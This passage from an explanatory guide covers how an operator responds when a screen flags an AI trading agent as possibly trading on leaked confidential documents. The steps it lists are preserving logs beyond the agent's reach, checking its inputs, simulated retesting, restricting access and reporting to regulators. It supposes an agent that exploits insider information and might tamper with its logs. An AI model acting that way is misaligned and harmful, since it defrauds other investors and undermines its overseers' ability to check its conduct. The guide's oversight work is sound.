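| Pause trading before earnings | $50,000 | $200,000 | 20% |
| Report outside the firm | $300,000 | $300,000 | 50% |

In the earlier screening examples, a first flag meant an 8% or 48% chance of misuse, depending on how common misuse was. The operator should preserve the logs and examine the inputs at 8%, and also pause the trades at 48%. It should report the agent only after a retest or the logs have strengthened the evidence. However, some firms have a legal duty to report suspicious trading and can't use this calculation as a reason to delay.

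The operator should **preserve the logs** immediately and store copies where the agent can't change them. This does almost no harm to an honest agent, while the only proof of misuse could be lost if the operator waits. Logs can also protect honest traders. The SEC complained that software on Sanchez's computer had wiped temporary internet files, but Aspen noted that any lost research would more likely have helped his defence.

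Someone who has not seen the agent's results should estimate the ceiling again, in case it was too low. This takes a few days at most and may spare an honest agent the steps that follow. However, the operator profits from the agent and may keep raising the ceiling until the flag disappears.

The operator can examine the agent's inputs by searching the logs for confidential documents, comparing when the agent opened them with when it placed its orders, and rerunning the trades without them. A false alarm wastes staff time and may expose private files to more people, but missing a real leak could do much more harm because every other agent with the same connection may be receiving the same leaked documents.

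**Retesting on new trades.** Waiting for new trades does little harm if the agent is honest, but it lets a dishonest agent keep trading. To prevent this, the operator can have the agent make simulated trades at live prices with all its usual inputs. The agent then can't profit from a leak while the operator collects evidence, though an honest agent also earns nothing in that time.

A sensible first step is to cut off the agent's access to the suspected folder. An agent that relies on public filings should do just as well without it, so the restriction should do little harm and provides another test. If the logs show that the agent has opened a company's draft results, the operator should stop it from trading that company until the results are public, whatever the value of p.

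Imposing broader restrictions can do harm, and so can delaying them. World Tree's broker, Charles Schwab, first asked how the firm allocated trades and requested its records. When the records made no sense, Schwab suspended the firm's block trading and later ended the relationship, all before the SEC began its investigation. Sanchez's broker acted faster, freezing his account when he tried to move €412,000 to a Spanish bank the day after he sold. If he had been guilty, a delay might have let the money disappear. But the SEC never proved its case, and a court order kept his assets frozen for 16 months.

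Reporting a flag to a regulator can start an investigation that lasts years. SEC Actions' *The SEC, Enforcement and Statistics* describes a case against the adviser Yorkville that arose at least partly from a statistical screen of fund performance. In 2018, six years after the SEC sued, a judge rejected almost all of its claims. But if the operator stays silent about real misuse, other investors keep losing money to the agent, and the operator may have to explain what it did after the flag. A useful report would include the full ledger, the ceiling and the date it was set, the number of agents screened, the logs, and any innocent explanations the operator could not rule out. It should call the result a flag and leave any accusation of insider trading to people who can establish whether anyone breached a duty.
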